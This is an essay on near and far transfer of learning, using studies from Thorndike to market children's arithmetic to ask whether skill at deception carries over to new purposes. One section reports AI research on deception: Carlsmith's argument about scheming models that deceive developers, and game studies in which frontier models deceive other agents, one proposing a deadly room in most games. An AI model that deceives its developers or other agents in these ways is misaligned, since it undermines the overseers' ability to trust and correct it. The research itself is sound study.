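# Near and far transfer in human learning, and what it implies about deception practised for one end and used for another

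## What transfer of learning is, and the question about deception

Transfer of learning is the effect of learning one task on learning or performing another. Psychologists have run experiments on it since 1901, and educators follow the results closely because schools teach most things for use elsewhere. The question of transfer also arises for deception. Suppose a woman has played poker for ten years and bluffs well. She now has to hide a surprise party from her husband, or hide from an auditor that she has been taking money from her employer. How much, if at all, would her practice at poker help her in either case?

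The subjects in most transfer experiments practised Latin, chess or memory games, not lying, so a conclusion about the poker player is an inference from those experiments.

Perkins and Salomon (1992), in their encyclopedia article *Transfer of Learning*, call transfer positive when earlier learning helps, as when someone who can drive a car learns more quickly to drive a truck. Transfer is negative when earlier learning gets in the way, as when a speaker carries the word order of a first language into a second. Often earlier learning has neither effect. Near transfer occurs between tasks that closely resemble each other in content and setting, such as repairing the engines of an old car model and a new one built much like it. Far transfer occurs between tasks that share little content or setting, as when a chess player applies "take control of the center" to politics.

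Perkins and Salomon warn that "near" and "far" are intuitive labels with no agreed measure of distance. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, think most cases are still easy to classify. For example, they call transfer from algebra to geometry near and from algebra to Chinese far. But researchers classify the same kind of case differently. *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?*, a paper on brain training in older people, counts a gain from one working-memory task to another as near transfer. *Is Cognitive Training Effective for Improving Executive Functions in Preschoolers?*, which pools 32 training studies, counts a gain from remembering locations to remembering words as far transfer, although both are working-memory tasks. Transfer from poker to an interview with an auditor would be at least as hard to classify.

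### Measuring what carries over

To measure transfer, an experimenter needs two tasks and two groups. One group trains on the first task and the control group does not. Then both groups learn the second task, and the experimenter compares how long they take. Payne (1982), in *Conducting Studies of Transfer of Learning*, a guide for US Air Force researchers studying how well flight simulators prepare pilots for aircraft, gives this formula:

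percent transfer = (C − X) / C × 100

C is the average time (or number of attempts, or errors) that the control group needs to reach a set standard on the second task. X is the same average for the trained group. If untrained pilots need 10 hours in the aircraft and simulator-trained pilots need 5, the simulator has saved 50% of the flying time.

The same calculation can be applied to bluffing, using invented numbers. An experimenter has one group of volunteers play poker for 60 evenings, while a control group doesn't play. Both groups then practise sticking to a false story under questioning until they can fool an interviewer three times in a row. The control group needs 20 practice interviews on average and the poker players need 14, so the saving is (20 − 14) / 20, or 30%. If the poker players had needed 25, perhaps because a blank face looks odd in conversation, the result would have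 been −25%, which is negative transfer.

The 30% saving doesn't take into account the amount of earlier training. Payne therefore gives another measure, the transfer effectiveness ratio, which divides the saving by that amount. In the invented case the ratio is 6 / 60, or 0.1, so ten evenings of poker save one practice interview. Poker would be an inefficient way to train for interviews. But for someone who has already played the 60 evenings because they like poker, the 30% is the figure that matters. People who learned a skill for one purpose and later find another use for it are usually in this position.

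Many studies compare test scores instead of time saved, and the tests use different scales. To make the results comparable, researchers divide the difference between the two group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ from one another. The result is a standardised effect size, written d or g (g includes a slight correction for small samples). In one experiment from the preschool analysis, Bergman Nutley and colleagues gave 24 children, aged about four, 25 sessions of computer practice at remembering locations, and compared them with 25 children who had no such practice. On a similar memory task g was 0.889. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained child did better than about 81% of the untrained ones. On two measures of reasoning g was −0.164 and −0.118, which means the trained children did slightly worse than the untrained ones. A g of 0.12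 would put the average trained person ahead of about 55% of the untrained group, compared with 50% if training had no effect.

### Control groups and missing studies

A gain over the control group is informative only if the control group was a fair comparison. A passive control group takes the tests and does nothing in between. *Inhibition Plasticity in Older Adults*, which used such a group, notes that its trained participants may have gained from the exercises, from being challenged in a new environment, or from their contact with the investigator.

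An active control group does another engaging activity, so that it matches the trained group in attention and expectation. Gobet and Sala argue that this activity should be mentally demanding, that participants should expect it to help them, and that it should lack only the ingredient under test. A questionnaire does not meet that standard. A laboratory in Padua that often gave its control groups biographical questionnaires reported medium to large benefits from memory training in older adults. A study that compared the same training with a demanding visual-search task found small near transfer and no far transfer. Weak comparisons have been common. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* covers trials from 2016 to 2018, six of which reported far transfer. Only one of the six had an active control group, and none had asked participants what they expected.

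Researchers dispute how much this matters. *Adaptive working memory training does not produce transfer effects* identifies the control group as the key reason training studies get different results. Au and colleagues, however, pooled earlier meta-analyses (studies that average the results of many others) and found no meaningful difference between active and passive groups. Gobet and Sala object that this pool included overlapping sets of studies and mixed near transfer with far. The objection about mixing seems sound, because their own analyses find little or no placebo effect in near transfer, so averaging the two could easily hide a placebo effect in far transfer. An experiment on bluffing would need the same care with its control group, since volunteers who believe that poker has made them good liars may lie more boldly for that reason alone.

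Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published while null results are not. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one in twenty tests of a useless training programme will look like a success by chance. If journals publish that one and never receive the other nineteen, the training appears to work. Gobet and Sala estimate that this bias inflates results in cognitive training by 0.05 to 0.10 standard deviations. That is a small amount, but the effects are small too. Their average for far transfer, across many kinds of training, is 0.12 before any correction and 0.00 once they count only studies with active control groups and allow for publication bias.

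Research on AI has a similar problem. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of dangerous properties, including deception, in systems available up to mid-2025. They chose the studies partly for their influence, and note that this probably over-represents striking positive findings because null results attract less attention.

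### Skill, willingness and what a lie is for

Deception skill is how well an agent can make others believe something false when it tries. Willingness to deceive is how readily it chooses to deceive when it could. An agent can have one without the other, though people often confuse them. A skilled poker bluffer may be scrupulously honest away from the table, and many people lie often but badly. AI researchers make the same distinction in different terms. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses "propensity" for whether AI agents scheme voluntarily and "capability" for whether they can scheme when instructed.

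Whether a researcher learns about a model's skill at deception or its willingness to deceive depends on the kind of test. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) puts language models into a text version of *Among Us*, a party game in which a few players are secret impostors who must eliminate the others without being caught. An impostor has to deceive to survive, so its success depends largely on skill, and its lies don't show whether it would have deceived if it had a choice.

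*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which an AI agent can deceive others but nobody tells it to. Four agents must spread themselves over four rooms. Three rooms hold food, and the fourth is a "death room" where agents lose points. Only one agent knows which room is the death room. It can earn the top score either by keeping this to itself or by warning the others and agreeing with them that it gets a food room alone. Eight frontier models each played 49 games in the informed role, and their rates of deception ranged from 6% to 100%.

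Those figures use a broad definition of deception that includes leaving others uninformed. Grok 4.6 reached 100% mostly by staying silent or going along with a plan that put another agent in the death room, and not everyone would call silence deception. Claude Opus 5, also at 100%, proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of its games, which is hard to call anything but deception. The rates measure how often the models deceived, not how well they did it.

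Willingness does not simply follow from general ability, either. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception in AI agents, compared models of similar coding ability and found that Claude models deceived more than GPT models when the test encouraged it. (Coding ability is of course not the same thing as skill at deceiving.)

The difference between skill and willingness matters for any claim about transfer, because practice could change either or both. If the poker players in the invented experiment told more lies afterwards, they might have become better at lying or merely more comfortable with it. To test skill, the experimenter has to make everybody lie, whereas a test of willingness has to let people choose whether to lie.

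Every deception also has an immediate aim, to make somebody believe something false, and an end, which is whatever the deceiver wants from that belief. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 1983 observation by the psychologist Heinz Wimmer and colleagues that a deceiver has to treat the other person's wrong belief as a sub-goal within a larger plan. In the card game, the false belief is that a weak hand is strong, and the end is to win the pot. In the party example, the false belief is that Saturday will be an ordinary evening, and the end is to delight the husband. The auditor is meant to believe that the accounts are in order, so that the deceiver can keep the money and stay out of prison.

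The portability of deception skill is the degree to which skill gained in deceiving for one end works in deceiving for another. A new end usually brings a new listener, new stakes and a new subject to know about, and each of these could make the skill fail. Someone who tells the same lie to the same listener in the same room, but for a new reason, hardly needs transfer at all.

### Why the question comes up for AI

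In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether an AI model might scheme, meaning behave well during training in order to gain power later. Such a model deceives its developers about its motives. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at roughly 25% if developers use the standard methods of the time to train a goal-directed model that understands its own situation and has somewhat more than human ability. Part of the worry is that "a very wide variety of goals would motivate scheming".

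A further claim is that a model that has learned to deceive could use that skill for whatever goal it has. The evidence on AI does not settle this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, finds growing experimental evidence of deceptive capabilities, but too little evidence to determine whether and how today's capabilities and propensities would generalise to a loss of human control.

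The argument that skill at deception would carry over from one purpose to another is very old. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes cleverness as the ability to achieve whatever aim we have set ourselves. He says it deserves praise when the aim is noble and is "mere smartness" when the aim is bad, but he treats it as the same faculty in both cases. Applied to lying, the argument is that producing a false belief in someone takes a good grasp of what they know and suspect, a consistent story, and a manner that gives nothing away. On this view, none of these depends on the lie's purpose, so a person or machine that has them can use them for any end.

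Carlsmith describes a modern version, in which a model's mind divides into a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine". If the goal in the slot changes, the engine works as before but pursues the new goal. Carlsmith doubts that real minds divide so cleanly, and gives the example of two applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob cares deeply about animals and wants the wages to donate to animal welfare. Fred is indifferent to animals and loves the work. The two are equally strong and intelligent, but Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's horror will keep interfering with his work. This is only a thought experiment, and Carlsmith gives counterexamples, such as spies who work capably inside governments they despise. Still, it shows how a person's end might affect how well they use a skill. The poker player may keep a straight face about the party but lose it in front of the auditor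 because she is frightened.

In another of Carlsmith's examples, a bond trader with years of good instincts may do badly trading cryptocurrency. The trader still aims at profit, but the instincts were suited to a different market. Psychologists usually argue against far transfer on these grounds. Perkins and Salomon describe research on chess, physics and medical diagnosis in which expert performance depends on a large store of specialised knowledge, while general principles seem to play a rather weak part. Such a skill can serve different ends equally well and still be useless in a new setting. The poker player could win money for charity as easily as for herself, but we couldn't infer from that how she would do on Thursday.

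Perkins and Salomon do not accept the extreme version of this view, because general knowledge can work together with local knowledge. How much she can use with the auditor then depends largely on what she learned at the table. Little will carry over if she learned mainly the odds and the betting habits of five friends, but rather more may if she also learned to track what another person believes and to stay calm while they test it.

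## Taxonomies of near and far transfer

An interview with an auditor may be near to poker or far from it, depending on which differences we count. The subject matter is new, but in both cases one person watches another across a table for signs of a lie. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blamed vagueness about such differences for a century of inconclusive argument about whether far transfer occurs. They wrote that researchers had been comparing "apples and oranges" because they did not specify how two tasks differed. They proposed a taxonomy with nine dimensions, on each of which two tasks can be near or far.

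A recent trial shows why it is not enough to label transfer simply as near or far. In *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*, Gilbert and Kim (2026) analysed a programme that taught reading through science and social studies in American primary schools. Thirty schools were randomly assigned to receive either the full three years or only the last year. Children who had the full programme did better on a state mathematics test 14 months after it ended. Gilbert and Kim call this far transfer because reading and mathematics are different subjects. But the test consisted mostly of word problems. In one, a cafeteria manager orders 1,251 cartons of milk on Monday, which is 879 more than on Thursday, and a child has to understand the sentence before starting the subtraction. Better reading explained about half of the gain in mathematics. The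 transfer was therefore far in terms of school subject, but somewhat nearer in terms of what the test required children to do.

### What carries over

Three of Barnett and Ceci's dimensions describe the content of transfer. One is the learned skill, which ranges from a fixed procedure, such as long division, to a general principle, such as changing only one thing at a time in an experiment. A poker player may have learned the procedure of waiting four seconds before every bet so that opponents learn nothing from her timing, but the same pause would look strange in conversation. She may also have learned the principle of working out what an opponent believes before deciding what to show them, which she could apply to anybody.

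Another dimension is the change in performance that the experimenter measures. Training may make people faster or more accurate, or it may change how they approach a problem. Someone may approach a new problem more sensibly than before and still get it wrong. If an experimenter records only whether an interviewer believed each volunteer, the poker players may seem to have gained nothing, even if they now think harder about what the interviewer already knows.

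Memory demands are the remaining content dimension. *Transfer*, a review for teachers of biology, divides successful transfer into three steps: people must recognise that earlier knowledge is relevant, recall it accurately and apply it. A test can leave all or only some of these steps to the learner. An experimenter who tells volunteers to use the bluffing technique they practised is testing only whether they can apply it. Without that hint, they have to think of the technique themselves, and people often fail to notice that an old solution fits a new problem. In the review's example, students who have met energy as "heat" in chemistry may fail to recognise it as "work" in biology. Liars may have an advantage here, because a person who is about to lie usually knows it, and that could bring earlier lies to mind.

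### Where and when it carries over

The other six dimensions describe the context. Knowledge domain is the subject matter. *Transfer* counts biodiversity as fairly near to plant biochemistry and climate policy as farther from it. Physical context is the place. A student may learn something in a library and need it in a classroom or at the beach. Temporal context is the time between learning and use, which may be ten minutes or several years.

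Functional context is the purpose of the activity, which changes when someone uses classroom arithmetic to decide what to buy at a grocery store. Social context depends on who else takes part, so it changes when a student who learned to solve problems alone has to solve them in a group. Modality is the form in which people learn or use the material. Hearing a lecture and then answering multiple-choice questions is a modest change of modality, while hearing a lecture on wood carving and then carving with a chisel is a large one.

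Most real cases are near on some dimensions and far on others. *Transfer* gives the example of a student who learns basic genetics in the autumn and, over the winter break, discusses with a relative the chance that the relative's baby will have brown eyes. The knowledge domain has hardly changed, and only a few months have passed. The social context is also near, since one person learned the material and one person is passing it on. But the student has gone from a classroom to a family gathering, from coursework to a question about an actual child, and from written exam answers to conversation. Calling the whole case "near" or "far" would leave out most of what we would want to know if the student got the answer wrong.

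### Purpose, and arithmetic in the market

Functional context covers the purpose for which a person uses a skill and the frame of mind that goes with it. It deserves more attention than the rest because it most closely matches a change in a deception's purpose. A report from the US National Science Foundation similarly lists learners' expectations about the purpose of their learning among the things that may affect whether they later use what they learned.

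A person's end can change while the functional context stays the same, because Barnett and Ceci's examples of functional contexts are broad kinds of activity, such as academic work, filling in tax forms and play. A man who lies to his landlord to protect a friend, and a year later lies to the same landlord to save himself money, has a new end, but both lies belong to everyday life. The poker player who faces an auditor has also changed functional context, from a game to something that could send her to prison.

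The best-known evidence that a skill can fail to transfer from one purpose to another comes from *Mathematics in the streets and in schools* (Nunes, Carraher and Schliemann, 1985), a study of five vendors aged 9 to 15 in the Brazilian city of Recife. The researchers posed as customers, asked for unusual quantities and had the children work out prices and change. The children got about 98% of the problems right, usually in their heads. A 12-year-old who sold coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each was asked for ten. He counted up in threes, to 105, 210 and 315, then added one more coconut to reach 350. Later the researchers gave the children a formal pencil-and-paper test built from the same kinds of sums. The children got 74% of the word problems and 37% of the bare sums right.

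The figures do not quite support the conclusion that the skill failed to survive a new purpose. The word problems and the bare sums were parts of one test and had the same purpose, yet the children did twice as well on the word problems. The new purpose can therefore hardly explain more than the drop from 98% to 74%, and even that may have other causes, since the children had also left the stall and picked up a pencil by then. The sample was very small, with five children.

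MIT News' *Study in India shows kids use different math skills* describes much larger studies that Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues ran in India and published in *Nature* in 2025. In Kolkata, the researchers bought vegetables from 201 children who worked in markets. A typical customer asked for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees, then handed over a 200-rupee note, for which the correct change was 163 rupees. The children solved problems like this 95 to 98% of the time by their second try. On a standard national test, however, only 32% of them could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number, and 54% could subtract one two-digit number from another twice in a row. A second study, of 400 market children in Delhi, had similar results. Only about 15% of those who also attended school had average proficiency in mathematics.

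The researchers also tested the opposite direction, with 200 pupils from 17 Delhi schools who did not work in markets. With pencil, paper, unlimited time and one chance to correct themselves, 96% could solve typical market problems. In a pretend market, 60% could.

In a third study, of more than 200 children in Delhi, the researchers varied the conditions for both groups:

| Problem and conditions | Market children correct | School children correct |
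|---|---|---|
| Market transaction or a problem of similar difficulty, limited time, no pencil or paper | 85% | 10% |
| Written division and subtraction, with pencil and paper | 45% | 59% |
| Word problem about a boy buying two vegetables, no aids | about 33% | under 1% |

The market problems and the school problems differed in more than purpose. Market problems are spoken, concern goods and money, and need a quick answer without paper. The school problems were written, and many of them had no story. Market children also seem to round, so that 43 times 11 becomes 43 times 10 plus another 43, while school children follow a written procedure. Banerjee's explanation is that the school children "learned an algorithm but didn't understand it." If so, part of what failed to transfer was a procedure that needs paper, and it would have failed without paper whatever the purpose. The two groups were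 also different children, with different lives and amounts of schooling, so a gap between them does not directly measure transfer.

The pretend market is the most useful comparison for our question because the same pupils had unlimited time and could use pencil and paper in both conditions, yet their success rate still fell by 36 percentage points. However, playing shop is not the same as earning a living. Purpose was also not the only thing that changed, since pupils playing shop had to keep track of a conversation as well as a sum.

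Some evidence suggests that these skills do transfer. *The Untapped Math Skills of Working Children in India*, an earlier working paper, found that many working children could solve problems about hypothetical sales of goods they did not sell. These problems kept the form of a sale but not its purpose, since nobody was buying anything. Saxe (1988), in *Candy Selling and Math Learning*, found that child candy sellers in Brazil who attended school used their street methods on school problems. Sellers with schooling also made limited use of school mathematics in their trade.

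Together, the studies suggest that the form of a problem affects children's success at least as much as its purpose does. If deception works the same way, the woman in our example would lose little skill if she told a practised lie for a new reason, and a good deal more if she had to write it down. This inference from children's arithmetic to lying is uncertain. To isolate the effect of purpose, an experimenter would have to ask a child the same question aloud at the same stall and change only whether the child believes it is a sale or a test.

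### Three changes to a lie

With the nine dimensions, we can describe more exactly what changes when someone deceives for a new reason. Suppose that for a month the woman has told her husband she is working late on Thursdays, when she is really arranging his surprise party. The table below compares this lie with three others.

In the first column, the party is over, and she tells him the same story on the same evenings to hide that she is playing poker with money she had promised to save. In the next, she is still hiding the party, but from his mother. In the last, she writes to an auditor to explain away money she has taken from her employer, so the end, target, medium and subject all change. The entries are rough judgements, and others might fill in a few of them differently.

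| Dimension | Same husband and story, new end | Same end, new target | New medium and subject matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | Same rehearsed story | Same story, but her knowledge of her husband's habits helps less | Only general principles, such as keeping a story consistent |
| Performance change | Same: he believes her | Same: his mother believes her | The explanation must also survive later checks |
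| Memory demands | Low: she repeats herself | Low: she knows she needs a cover story | Higher: she must see what in the old lie is still useful |
| Knowledge domain | Same | Slightly different: what his mother knows | Very different: bookkeeping |
| Physical context | Same home | His mother's house | An office |
| Temporal context | Weeks later | Same month | A year later |
| Functional context | From arranging a treat to hiding a broken promise | Same | From family life to work and the law |
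| Social context | One listener | One listener | Several readers who can compare notes |
| Modality | Speech | Speech | Writing and documents |

In the first column, the new end changes the functional context and shifts the temporal context by a few weeks. The change would have been even smaller if she had used the story the following month to arrange a surprise holiday, because almost nothing except the treat would have been different.

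But a new end can also indirectly change many other dimensions at once, because it affects what other people do. The lie about the party only has to last until the party, and the husband will be pleased when he learns the truth, but the lie about poker has to last as long as she keeps playing. If she loses, he may notice their savings shrinking and start asking about money, which is a new subject. She may then have to alter a bank statement, which is a new modality, and persuade his brother as well, which changes the social context.

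The table has no separate row for fear, which might give her away in front of the auditor. Functional context covers some of it because it includes frame of mind, and the National Science Foundation report lists the learner's internal states as a separate influence on transfer.

A claim that skill at deception transfers to a new end can therefore mean that it transfers when the other dimensions stay fixed, or that it transfers even when they change along with the end. The second claim is much stronger and is usually the one that matters in practice.

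### Distance without a scale

The taxonomy's dimensions have no common unit, so we can't use it to say whether a change from speech to writing is bigger than a delay of six months. Barnett and Ceci also don't weight the dimensions by importance. We therefore can't add up the changes to measure how far a deception has transferred from the original practice, and if we just counted the dimensions that changed, a new room would matter as much as a new subject.

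Without a scale, researchers may also judge the distance after they have seen the result. *Transfer* compares two studies of whether quizzes help students apply what they have learned. In Butler's study, students successfully applied facts about bat wings to the design of aircraft. In the study by Wooldridge and colleagues, quizzes did not help students go from one idea in a textbook section on evolution to another idea in the same section. The review explains the difference by saying that bats and aircraft are fairly near in knowledge domain, whereas the two ideas about evolution are much farther apart. Most people would probably have guessed the reverse. The explanation may be right, since both kinds of wing have to produce lift, but if researchers count failure as a reason to call a case far, no result could disprove the rule that far transfer is difficult.

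Some critics would abandon the idea of distance. Becker (2023), in *The Spatial Metaphors of Transfer*, argues that the idea treats learning as cargo that people carry from place to place, and biases researchers toward one-way journeys. According to *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, Carraher and Schliemann, who had worked on the Recife study, later concluded that the benefits of improving the concept of transfer would not outweigh the problems with the metaphor.

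Defenders can answer that the taxonomy is useful without a total. Barnett and Ceci themselves think it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer, because the studies differ in so many ways. That would count against averages like the one Gobet and Sala calculated, although such an average is still informative for someone who wants to know what to expect from a typical training programme. Other researchers have found the scheme workable. Zelinski (2009) adapted it to review training studies in older adults, and *A Special Issue Introduction*, written for a 2026 journal issue on cognitive psychology in education, still uses its six context dimensions. (Of course, people can find a classification convenient without its being right.)

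We can sometimes tell which of two lies is farther from the original without weighting the dimensions. In the table, the letter to the auditor is at least as far from the original lie as the story for the mother-in-law in every row, and farther in most, so we can call it farther overall however much each row counts. But the lie about poker is farther from the original than the lie to the mother in functional context, and nearer in physical context and in the skill it requires, so we can't rank those two without knowing how much each dimension matters.

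Researchers could also try to measure distance directly. The Learning Scientists' *Learner Perceived Similarity and Transfer* describes a study in which participants grouped pictures of animals on a screen and the researcher measured the distances between the pictures. Participants generally placed ladybugs closer to other ladybugs than to other insects, which matched the categories the researcher had chosen beforehand. Volunteers could sort descriptions of lies in the same way before anyone tested how well skill transferred between them, which would remove the temptation to judge distance by how much transfer the tests found. But the sorting would show only how similar the lies seem to people, and two lies that seem alike may require different skills.

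To estimate the weights, an experimenter would have to vary the dimensions. With two settings for each, near and far, the nine dimensions give 2⁹, or 512, combinations, far too many to test. Changing one dimension at a time takes only ten groups, one with every dimension near and nine with a single dimension far. That design would not detect cases where two changes together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, as might happen if a liar had to learn bookkeeping while frightened. But two groups are enough for the narrower question about portability, which is whether a new end by itself makes a practised liar less convincing. Both groups would tell the same story to the same kind of listener, but for different reasons.

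## Transfer through shared elements

Whether those two groups would be equally convincing depends on what people acquire when they practise a skill. The oldest answer is that they strengthen the whole mind. Taatgen (2013), in *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills*, traces this doctrine, called formal discipline, back to Plato's *Republic*. Its supporters held that Latin and mathematics train the mind much as exercise trains a muscle, and that a trained mind does better at unrelated tasks. According to *Efficacy of Latin Studies in the Information Age*, American schools and colleges justified teaching Latin until the 1920s on the grounds that it improved students' English and taught them to think logically. If formal discipline is right, ten years of bluffing might strengthen a poker player's general self-control or cunning, which the player could then use to deceive anyone for any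 reason.

### Judging the size of paper shapes

The American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth ran the first well-known experiments that challenged this view. *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (Thorndike and Woodworth, 1901) describes one in which six people guessed the areas of paper shapes with only three reference squares to look at. Some of the shapes were rectangles of nearly the same proportions, and others were triangles, circles and irregular figures. The participants then made one to two thousand practice guesses on similar rectangles, checking the true area after each guess. Afterwards they judged the original shapes again without seeing the answers.

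The table gives each person's average error after practice as a percentage of the error before it, so a figure below 100% means improvement.

| Person | Rectangles like those in practice | Other shapes |
|---|---|---|
| T. | 67% | 70% |
| Be. | 29% | 19% |
| Br. | 61% | 83% |
| J. W. | 111% | 175% |
| W. | about 26% | 118% |
| E. B. | 42% | 75% |

The median error fell by about half on the rectangles and by about a fifth on the other shapes, where two people got worse. Even on the rectangles, part of the skill depended on seeing the right answer each time. By the end of practice, E. B.'s average error was only 0.4 square centimetres, but in the final test it was 4.1 on rectangles and 7.9 on other shapes.

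The subject Be. was the exception, with a larger gain on the unpractised shapes. Thorndike and Woodworth explain that Be. had discovered that he consistently guessed wrong in one direction and learned to correct for it, which helps with triangles as much as with rectangles.

Thorndike and Woodworth also found that skill could be uneven even within the practised task. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 and 3.1 for an area of 42. With ten guesses at each size, that gap could easily be due to chance, but across all the participants there were more such jumps than chance would produce. In another set of experiments, they had people practise marking every word that contained both *e* and *s*, and tested them before and after on marking other kinds of words.

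Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that improvement in one mental function rarely brings equal improvement in another, however similar the two are. This was strong evidence against formal discipline, because a stronger faculty for judging size should have improved judgments of circles too. But the experiment had six participants and no control group, so we can't tell how much their results would have changed just from taking the test twice. Thorndike and Woodworth also tested only closely related tasks. They thought everyday observation and some preliminary experiments had already ruled out transfer between distant ones.

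They also acknowledge that they measured how well people did on a single test and not how fast those people improved afterward, which is another limit. A poker player might do no better than anyone else in her first interview with an auditor and still learn more from it.

In the 1920s Thorndike directly challenged the case for Latin. According to Time's *Education*, his findings led schools to drop Latin and Greek sooner.

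### What counts as an element

In place of formal discipline, Thorndike proposed the theory of identical elements, which holds that practice at one task helps with another only so far as the two have parts in common. On this theory, Latin makes French easier because many of the words are similar, and not because Latin has trained the mind. In the experiment with paper shapes, the shared part might be a remembered standard, as when someone judges that a triangle is about as big as a rectangle of 49 square centimetres, or it might be a habit like Be.'s. (Charles Judd's dart-throwing experiments of 1908, which *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning* treats as an early challenge to the theory, raised the possibility that people also transfer principles they have understood.)

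The theory's weakness was that nobody had defined an element. *Transfer*, a chapter on training from the US National Academies, explains why this matters. Researchers reason in a circle if they first observe transfer and then decide which elements the tasks must have shared. But the elements are hard to identify in advance, and two experiments from the chapter show how much appearances can mislead.

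In the first study, by MacKay, people who spoke both English and German said the same sentence 12 times, as fast as they could. By the end, it took them about two seconds. They then said it just as fast in the other language, although the mouth movements were completely different.

Logan and Klapp gave people sums such as "A + 2 = C", which they could check by counting along the alphabet. At first, each extra step added 486 milliseconds to the time they took to answer. After 12 sessions of nearly 500 problems each, it added 45. When the experimenters then changed the letters but kept the task the same, the time per step went back nearly to where it had started.

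Both results make sense once we know what the participants had learned. The speakers had practised putting together the meaning of a new sentence and were already fluent in the sounds of both languages. In the alphabet experiment, people had stopped counting and were remembering the answers to particular problems, and those answers were useless with new letters. But most people would not have predicted either result from the tasks alone.

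### Production rules and the overlap formula

Mark Singley and John Anderson defined the elements more exactly in *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill* (1989). Their element is the production rule, a learned rule for what to do given a certain goal and situation. *Skill Acquisition* (Anderson, 1985) gives an example from the programming language LISP: if the goal is to get the first item of a list, then write the command CAR followed by the name of the list.

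Beginners have few such rules, so they copy from examples, which is slow. In Anderson's data, students who defined their first LISP function made a median of two errors in the form of the definition and took a median of 237 seconds to type it. On their second function, which was more complex, the medians fell to zero errors and 96 seconds. Anderson attributes the improvement to students condensing the steps of working from an example into new rules that gave the result directly.

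If we can list the rules that two tasks require, we can predict transfer by counting:

predicted saving on task B after learning A = rules B shares with A / all rules B needs

Suppose the woman's lie to her husband about working late needs 10 rules, her letter to the auditor needs 40, and eight rules appear in both. Practising the lie to her husband should then save her 8/40, or 20%, of the learning she needs for the letter. Practising the letter first should save her 8/10, or 80%, of the learning she needs for the lie to her husband. So if the theory is right, mastering an elaborate deception prepares someone for a simple one much better than mastering the simple one prepares them for the elaborate one.

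Singley and Anderson also took into account how often each rule comes up. If the woman uses each of the eight shared rules three times in the letter and each of the other 32 once, the shared rules make up 24 of 56 uses, and the predicted saving rises from 20% to 43%.

To test such predictions, Singley and Anderson taught students from a secretarial school to use text editors for three hours a day over six days. Two of the editors, ED and EDT, showed one line of text at a time, while the third, Emacs, showed a page. Each day the students worked through printed pages that each had six corrections marked. Some switched editors after two or four days.

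Students who used ED on the first day needed 115 seconds for each correction. Those who came to ED on the third day, after two days of EDT, needed 46, and those who had used ED all along needed 44. Practice with EDT had therefore saved 69 seconds, while the same amount of practice with ED itself had saved 71, and Singley and Anderson would call this 69/71, or 97%, transfer. (By Payne's formula, which compares the saving with the untrained time, it would be only 60%.)

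Singley and Anderson then looked only at the time students spent planning, because the students could already type well. The table compares the transfer they observed with the amount they had predicted from the shared rules.

| Planning task | Editor practised | New editor | Observed transfer | Predicted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the right line | ED | EDT | 87% | 68% |
| Finding the right line | EDT | ED | 91% | 75% |
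| Finding the right line | ED or EDT | Emacs | 61% | 39% |
| Changing the line | ED | EDT | 105% | 90% |
| Changing the line | EDT | ED | 99% | 85% |
| Changing the line | ED or EDT | Emacs | 62% | 27% |

The National Academies chapter says that the data strongly supported the predictions, which came from a set of 107 rules for the three editors. That is fair about the pattern, since transfer was much greater where the editors shared more rules. But the students transferred more than predicted in all six comparisons, and about twice as much as predicted for Emacs. Taatgen concludes that the model was missing something.

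The formula also can't produce a figure below zero, so it leaves out negative transfer. And it assumes that people who haven't practised A start B without any of the shared rules. If everyone already knows them, the control group has the same advantage, and practice at A saves nothing. Taatgen describes a study by Frensch and Geary in which extra practice at simple addition barely helped people add numbers with several columns. Frensch and Geary attributed this to the participants already being very good at simple addition. Similarly, a woman who learned to keep a straight face at school can't learn it from poker.

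### Subgoals and final ends

The goal in a production rule is usually immediate. A programmer who wants the first element of a list writes CAR whether the program is for a bank or a children's game. *Transfer of Skills Among Programming Languages* (Anderson, 1995) accordingly describes production rules as knowledge that people can apply across many domains whenever they have the relevant goal.

An experiment by Elio, which Taatgen also analyses, supports this. People memorised a six-step procedure for rating the pollution in a sample of water and used it on 50 problems, then solved 50 more with a new procedure. For one group, the new procedure kept the calculations on the raw measurements but combined the results differently. People did the practised calculations faster than new ones, even though the overall plan had changed. However, both procedures had the same end, which was to rate the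 water.

If lying works in the same way, a liar may have a rule such as "if the goal is to stop someone asking about a subject, then give a short answer and ask them a question." That rule would work as well for hiding a party as for hiding a theft. She might instead have learned a narrower rule, such as "if my husband asks about Thursday, then mention the quarterly report." This would also work for a new end if the listener and the story stayed the same, but it would be useless with the auditor. A rule would be tied to one end only if that end were part of its "if" clause, for example because she had learned to change the subject only when the secret was pleasant.

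The theory does not rule out such a clause. According to the National Academies chapter, theories of this kind hold that transfer often fails because people have learned rules with conditions that are too specific. Varied practice should help, but the chapter reports little evidence that people generalise from it to very different situations unless they notice the similarity or somebody points it out. The poker player has bluffed thousands of times for one kind of reason, so she may never have had a chance to learn which of her habits depend on that reason.

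### Knowledge tied to its use

Two tasks can depend on the same fact without sharing any rules. A student reading a LISP program has to work out that CAR gives the first element of a list. When writing a program, the student starts out wanting the first element and has to work out that CAR is the function to use. These tasks use different rules, so the overlap formula predicts that practising one won't help with the other. Researchers call this the use-specificity of knowledge.

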